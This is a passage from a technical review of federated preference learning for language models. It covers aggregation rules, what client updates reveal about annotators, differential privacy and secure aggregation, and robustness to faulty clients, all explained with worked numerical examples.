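Only the full method improved on the starting model. Standardization matters even though routing never averages rewards. The language model learns by comparing several responses to the same question, and if the router sends two of those responses to different clients, the difference between their scores partly reflects how each client scales its rewards.

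The adaptive rule didn't do poorly in every test. It was slightly more accurate than routing when the training questions came from a different source than any client's data. On open-ended medical questions about images, its judge's score was close to routing's (9.12 versus 9.36).

Routing does little to resolve conflicting preferences. In the May version, the router is trained to predict which client an example came from. Its target is the same for the preferred and rejected responses, so swapping them would not change its loss, and it learns nothing about anyone's preferences before reinforcement learning begins. If two clients ask similar questions but want opposite answers, the router has no basis for choosing between them. The February version did use preferences, by training the router to make the combined reward predict each client's labels. But the tests mostly use questions with correct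 answers, where the router needs to pick the most competent reward model.

### Survey answers and open-ended responses

The survey experiments test whether a model can predict how groups would answer a multiple-choice question. One question asks whether Germany has too much, too little or about the right amount of influence in the EU. A model can learn to predict what share of each group would pick each option and still write the same text as before when a user asks about Germany's role in Europe. Neither study of the combination rules measured text of this kind, and Srewa and colleagues leave long-form writing to future work.

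A model's stated percentages, the frequencies of its sampled answers and its probabilities for the first token of each option can give different results for the same distribution, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating them as interchangeable. They also distinguish between matching a population's answers, covering the range of views people hold, and following one specified view. APPA's rewards measure only the first.

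A survey can exaggerate the conflict between groups. People from two countries who answer the question about Germany differently might both like a reply that explains the arguments on each side, which isn't an option in the survey. A survey can also miss conflict, because people who choose the same option may want replies of different length, tone or detail.

The open-ended tests with images are closer to ordinary use, but they used a language model to score helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics by a common standard. The scores therefore don't show whether the responses fit any client's own preferences better. Members of each group could test this directly by comparing free-text responses from models trained with the different rules.

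## What leaves the client, and what it reveals about the annotator

Keeping comparisons on the client doesn't make them private, because the client still sends something computed from them. In federated DPO, it sends a model update. Every margin is 0 when training starts, so swapping the preferred and rejected responses exactly reverses the gradient. If a client has only one comparison, as the smallest client in the Reddit summary data does, the label alone determines which of two opposite directions the first gradient takes. A client with more comparisons sends a mixture of such gradients, but if its labels express one consistent taste, the mixture still reflects that taste.

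Trained models can also retain traces of their data. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) cites an audit that detected traces of particular prompts in models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The audit is only indirect evidence about federated preference learning.

### What each design sends

| Design | What a client sends | What this could reveal |
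|---|---|---|
| Federated DPO | Adapter update | Subjects of the prompts, kinds of response the client prefers |
| pFedDPO | Update to the whole base model | The same, because the base learns from the same labels as the private adapter |
| FedBiscuit | Update to one selector, and a loss for every selector at each regrouping | Which group's preferences the client shares, and how closely |
| FedVPA-GP | Updates to the selector and encoder, mean and variance of the hidden preference vector, number of comparisons | Where the client's tastes lie relative to other clients', and how much it labels |
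| PluralLLM | Updated weights of the preference predictor | How the group tends to answer |
| Reward loops built on PluralLLM | A score for each answer the server sends | The group's opinion on questions the server chose |

Small messages can be easier to interpret than large ones. An adapter update has millions of entries, while a FedBiscuit client in the summary task sends 21 losses, one for each of three selectors at each of seven regroupings. These losses directly rank the selectors by how well they fit the client, and the server holds the selectors, so it can check what kind of answer each one favors. Revealing a client's group is harmless if the groups differ over answer length, but not if they differ over religion or politics.

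In FedVPA-GP, Koo and colleagues build each client's prior from its peers' means and variances, so other clients also receive this information. Each client keeps a separate weight for every peer, so the values presumably arrive with an identifier that stays the same across rounds.

The groups in the reward loops have so far been countries and large demographic groups with published survey results, so their scores reveal little that wasn't already public. A group whose views aren't public, such as a hospital department, would reveal more. The predictor that Srewa and colleagues use also needs some of a group's real answers, which stay private only if the group runs the predictor itself.

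### Differential privacy for a comparison and for an annotator

Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on one part of the data. Let M be a training procedure that includes random noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in that part. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. The formula is the same for a comparison and for an annotator, but the datasets differ in other ways:

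- **Per comparison:** D and D′ differ in one comparison.
- **Per annotator:** D and D′ differ in everything that one annotator contributed.

Suppose δ is 0 and an observer who knows all the other data thinks the dataset is equally likely to be D or D′. With ε = 0.5, seeing the trained model can raise the probability of either one to at most 62%. But if the guarantee covers only single comparisons, ε adds up across a person's labels. For a chatbot user with 13 comparisons, it reaches 6.5, and the observer could become more than 99.8% certain which dataset was used.

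The guarantee needs to cover each annotator rather than each choice, because a person's taste shows in the pattern of their choices. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same argument against protecting single items, and adds that just increasing the noise to cover all of a user's items severely harms the model. Even a per-annotator guarantee doesn't hide what a group has in common. If a model learns that cardiologists prefer blunt answers, it reveals something about every cardiologist, including those who never took part.

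Annotator-level privacy requires more noise in the average update when there are few clients, because the noise must hide the largest update that any one client could send. A server can shorten any update longer than C to length C (clipping), sum the updates, add random noise with standard deviation C to each parameter of the sum, and divide by the number of clients. Across the 4.194 million adapter parameters in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the noise would have a length of about 2,048 C divided by the number of clients. The average update can't be longer than C, but the noise would have a length of about 410 C with five clients and 0.2 C with 10,000.

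Theory for centralized training also shows that privacy reduces accuracy more when datasets are small. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) proves that protecting only the labels adds error of at least order √d / (n(ε + δ)), for n labels and d reward parameters. Sampling error usually shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n, so the error from privacy matters most when n is small. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, likewise find that privacy adds a separate term to the error, and that the sample size and privacy level determine which term dominates.

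### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any single one. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold 3, 5 and −2. Clients 1 and 2 share the number 10, clients 1 and 3 share 4, and clients 2 and 3 share 7. They send

3 + 10 + 4 = 17, 5 − 10 + 7 = 2, and −2 − 4 − 7 = −13

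and the sum is 6, as it would be without the masks. Real protocols use much larger numbers and can cope with clients that disconnect. The sum itself can still reveal something, especially with few clients, so secure aggregation complements differential privacy but doesn't replace it.

Jiang and colleagues write that nobody has integrated secure aggregation with preference optimization, and that doing so would require new protocols for losses that compare two responses. But plain federated DPO doesn't seem to need new protocols, because the server only needs a weighted sum of vectors, regardless of which loss produced them.

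Methods that treat clients differently conflict with secure aggregation. FedBiscuit's server needs each client's losses to form groups, and FedVPA-GP's server needs each client's mean to cluster the clients. The adaptive rule in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* needs each group's past rewards. Secure aggregation would hide all of these values.

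Clients could avoid some of the conflict by doing more of the work. In FedBiscuit, each client could choose its own selector and upload one slot per selector, with zeros in the slots it didn't train. The server would learn each selector's total but not who contributed to it. With three selectors, the upload would triple. A federated EM-DPO would fit this scheme well, because its server needs only averages and weighted sums.

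The adaptive rule's combined reward is the logarithm of a sum with one term per group, so each group could compute its own term. But then the server could no longer check whether a group had understated its past rewards to gain weight.

### Privacy claims and measured costs

Most papers on federated preference learning claim to preserve privacy on the grounds that the raw data stay local. Wu and colleagues state that other clients cannot infer any information about a client's data, but the main text gives no proof or measurement. The claim is also too strong, since every participant receives a selector that depends on the others' labels. Koo and colleagues claim to protect privacy but do not use differential privacy or secure aggregation, or test for leakage. Fan and colleagues claim "robust privacy preservation" but leave formal guarantees to future work. *PluralLLM* makes a similar claim,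 although it acknowledges that shared parameters can expose sensitive information and that the risk may be greater for some groups.

Jiang and colleagues tested differential privacy in federated DPO on a 16-million-parameter model with five clients and 60 test comparisons. Centralized training without noise picked the preferred response about 67% of the time, and the federated versions did worse at every privacy level. The federated results didn't improve steadily as ε rose, which the researchers attribute to the small amount of data.

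The paper's formula sets the noise's standard deviation to C√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε for each of 4,096 parameters. With δ = 0.00001, the noise vector is about 62 times as long as the longest possible clipped gradient, even at ε = 5, the paper's weakest privacy setting. The formula covers only a single release, and its standard proof requires ε below 1, so the stated ε values don't describe the privacy of a 50-round run.

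Centralized experiments give somewhat better evidence about the cost:

- *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) trains a one-billion-parameter model on 38,821 comparisons with privatized labels. Its score rises from 0.530 at ε = 0.1 to 0.554 at ε = 0.5 and 0.607 at ε = 2.
- Cho and Sun apply differential privacy only to the reward model. On HH-RLHF with Gemma-2B-IT, their method beat earlier private methods across privacy levels. This ranks private methods against one another and doesn't measure what privacy itself costs.

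*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) explains why simple methods lose so much. Adding noise to gradients protects the whole comparison but perturbs a very large number of parameters. Randomized response, which flips some labels before training, protects only the label and biases DPO. At ε = 1, it flips 27% of labels, which shrinks a log-odds margin of 2.9 to 0.9. The paper's method adds noise to an intermediate term of the DPO loss.

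*Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines federated learning with formal differential privacy. The method treats client feedback on synthetic text as a preference ranking and uses DPO to improve that text. It closes up to 68% of the gap in next-word prediction between fully private and non-private training, compared with 10% for the best methods that train on clients directly. But the synthetic text is meant to resemble the clients' data, so the result doesn't show how well a private model would learn people's opinions of its answers.

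Anything computed from a differentially private reward model keeps the same privacy guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't go back to the private data. If the clients in FedBis trained their selector privately, the server could use it to label its own prompts and train the language model without further privacy loss.

### From simulation to users' devices

These federated preference experiments simulate their clients. Wu and colleagues used an Nvidia A100, Fan and colleagues an RTX 3090, and PluralLLM an A30. Wu and colleagues point to language models that already run on iPhones, but running a model on a phone is different from training it there on the owner's preferences. Koo and colleagues call their method "readily deployable" because it adds little communication and takes only 1.18 times as long per round as federated DPO, but these are measures of overhead, not of performance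 on real phones. None of these experiments involved a deployed system that learns from comparisons on users' devices.

### Faulty clients and honest minorities

A deployed system would also have to cope with clients that send faulty or malicious updates. Robust aggregation rules limit the damage by ignoring updates that differ too much from the rest. One such rule takes the median of each parameter instead of the average. Jiang and colleagues point out that these rules assume honest clients send similar updates, an assumption that fails when the clients' preferences differ. In their example, a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions may send updates that look the same as those from someone spreading medical misinformation.

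In the earlier example, seven of ten equally weighted clients always pick A and three always pick B. At the pooled optimum, each majority client pushes the margin by +0.3 and each minority client by −0.7, so the average is zero. The median is +0.3 there and stays positive at every margin, so training with the median keeps moving toward A, as it would without the minority.

Jiang and colleagues suggest comparing updates with those of a few trusted clients, or checking a client's preferences on prompts where safe behavior is already known. They acknowledge that neither solves the underlying problem. Comparing updates with those of trusted clients could exclude any minority not represented among them. Checking preferences on known prompts seems less harmful to minorities, since someone with unusual but harmless tastes could still pass. Both checks require the server to examine individual clients,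 which again conflicts with secure aggregation.

Clipping avoids judging which clients are honest, but it isn't neutral, because the clients that the model serves worst tend to have the largest gradients and so lose the most influence. If the server limits each gradient in the example to 0.3, training settles on a probability of 87% for A instead of 70%. The usual way of providing annotator-level privacy requires clipping, so it can shift a model toward the majority even before the server adds noise.
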